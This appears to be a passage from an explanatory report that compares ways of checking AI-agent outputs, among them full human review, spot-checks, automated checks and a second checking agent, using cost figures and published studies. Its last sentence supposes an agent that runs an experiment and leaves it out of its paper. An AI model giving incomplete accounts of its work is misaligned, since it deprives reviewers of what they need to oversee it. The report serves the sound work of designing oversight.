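The best method depends on how long a missed error takes to correct. Lijo calculates a break-even time by dividing the time a faster method saves by the number of extra errors it misses. The faster method is worthwhile only if correcting a missed error takes less than that. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, consultants using GPT-4 saved 7 to 12 minutes but were 14 to 25 percentage points more likely to be wrong, depending on whether they had been introduced to prompting. Using the model was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to correct.

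In the worked example, the combined method saves about 434 hours compared with full review and misses 1.3 more errors. It is the better choice unless a missed error loses the team more than about 340 hours. With the weaker second agent, that threshold falls to 45 hours. The comparison depends heavily on how well the second agent performs, which most teams have never measured.

If errors are costly, a team can also run the automated checks and the second agent first, then read every output that passes. The next table adds the hours spent on checking to the cost of the missed errors.

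| Method | Total hours if an escaped error costs 10 | Total hours if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 500 | 5,000 |
| Full review | 600 | 1,500 |
| 5% spot-check | 505 | 4,825 |
| Automated checks | 319 | 3,019 |
| Combined method | 179 | 1,193 |
| Combined method, weaker second agent | 262 | 2,037 |
| Both checks, then full review of the rest | 451 | 667 |

If each missed error wastes 10 hours, full review takes more time than it saves, because it needs 12.5 hours to find each error. Of the methods listed, the combined method then has the lowest total of hours spent checking and hours lost to missed errors. If each missed error wastes 100 hours, the best option is to run both checks and then read everything they passed. This takes 427 hours and misses 2 or 3 errors, so it is both faster and more accurate than full review. Reading what the checks passed is worthwhile when a missed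 error wastes more than about 41 hours, or about 24 with the weaker agent.

These figures assume that readers still catch 80% of the errors that got past both checks. They would probably catch fewer, since those errors are rarer and harder to find. If they caught only 40%, the team would miss about 7 errors, still fewer than with full review alone.

### Computing costs

Having an AI model read a paper is cheap compared with human time, but prices vary widely. In Litvak's test with 100 planted errors, the best system, GPT-5.5, cost about 30 cents per paper. Refine.ink, a commercial review service, cost about $50 per paper and found 14 fewer errors than GPT-5.5. It was strong on statistics and study design and found some errors that other systems missed. But the general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding Refine.ink and another commercial tool raised the total only to 93.

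AI review can also be cheap at scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI conference produced an AI review for each of 22,977 submissions in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. The system reviewed each paper in several stages, using a code interpreter and web search, and then criticised its own draft.

Checking a paper costs more when it involves running experiments. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that extracts a paper's claims and checks them against the literature, the derivations and the code. It can also run the code when a claim can't be settled any other way. The AI models cost $3.20 per paper on average, but the total was $14.40 per paper when at least one experiment finished. That happened for 14 of the 28 papers with code, and only 8 produced a result that could support or contradict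 a claim.

At an assumed $60 per hour of human time, full review of the 1,000 outputs would cost $30,000. The next table converts the computing costs into hours at the same rate.

| Check applied to 1,000 papers | Computing cost or fee | Equivalent human hours |
|---|---|---|
| One review by GPT-5.5 | $300 | 5 |
| AAAI's review system | Under $1,000 | Under 17 |
| FactReview without running code | $3,200 | 53 |
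| FactReview with a completed experiment for every paper | $14,400 | 240 |
| Refine.ink | $50,000 | 833 |

At these prices, adding a GPT-5.5 review would raise the example's total only from 66 hours to about 71. FactReview without code would bring it to about 120. Refine.ink would cost more than having people read everything, so it makes sense only for a few important papers.

Running all nine of Litvak's general-purpose models once on a paper would cost only about $2, but a person spending five minutes on each comment would need 27 hours to check them all, including duplicates.

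### Measured comparisons

No published experiment appears to have compared full review, spot-checks, automated checks and a combination of them on the same agent-written outputs. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who review with AI help.

Yue and colleagues tested three ways of reviewing 36 papers, 8 of them written by AI. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience did the reviews, and no student reviewed the same paper in more than one way.

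| Help available | Minutes per paper | Known issues found per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 5.6 |
| Report from Codex | 33.7 | 7.1 |
| Report from FactReview | 24.8 | 9.4 |

Students with a FactReview report found 68% more issues in about a quarter of the time, not counting the time the system took to produce the report. Annotators identified the known issues from a list of claims that FactReview's software had initially proposed. They removed invalid claims and added missing ones, but the list may still have favoured FactReview. A student who spends 25 minutes on a paper and a report probably relies heavily on the report, so an issue missing from both the report and the list could go unnoticed.

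Studies in other fields have found smaller savings. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against legal requirements. Those who received AI recommendations with quotations from the case files were 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), staff who extracted information from clinical-trial plans took a median of 90 minutes when they corrected an AI draft and 150 minutes when they started from an empty spreadsheet. In all these studies, a person went through every document. The worked example saves 87% of the hours largely because nobody reads most of the outputs in full.

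Lijo also compared two agent-only arrangements. In one, Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, drafted the financial briefs and Sonnet 5.5 checked them. In the other, Sonnet wrote the briefs alone. Neither arrangement let an error through in 20 sets of filings, but drafting with Haiku and checking with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as using Sonnet alone and took 3.2 times as long. A second agent adds nothing if the first makes no mistakes, but a team has to check a fair number of the first agent's outputs to know whether that is the case.

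*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) is the closest match to the worked example. It uses records of real errors to simulate ways of checking applications for US food assistance before payment. States must keep payment errors below 6% of benefits to avoid new charges, and 27 states and districts started at or above that level. In one method, staff search the cases that a statistical model rates as risky. In another, they check specific discrepancies flagged by AI. A combined method uses the risk scores to decide which flags staff check first and which unflagged cases they search afterwards.

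The AI flags alone brought 19 of the 27 below 6%, the risk scores alone brought 25, and the combination brought 26. Where the risk scores alone and the combination both reached the target, the risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. The errors came from government audits, but Chohlas-Wood had to assume how well the AI and the staff would perform, for example that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, and that staff would need 5 minutes per flag but 10 minutes to search one part of a case.

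The combination kept its cost advantage when these assumptions changed. The success of AI flags alone depended much more on which kinds of error the AI could detect. When Chohlas-Wood varied this, the number of states and districts that reached the target ranged from 14 to 27. Income that an applicant never reported leaves no trace in the documents, so AI that reads only those documents can't flag it, however many staff are available to check its flags. Similarly, a reviewer who sees only an agent's paper can't detect an experiment that the agent ran but left out.
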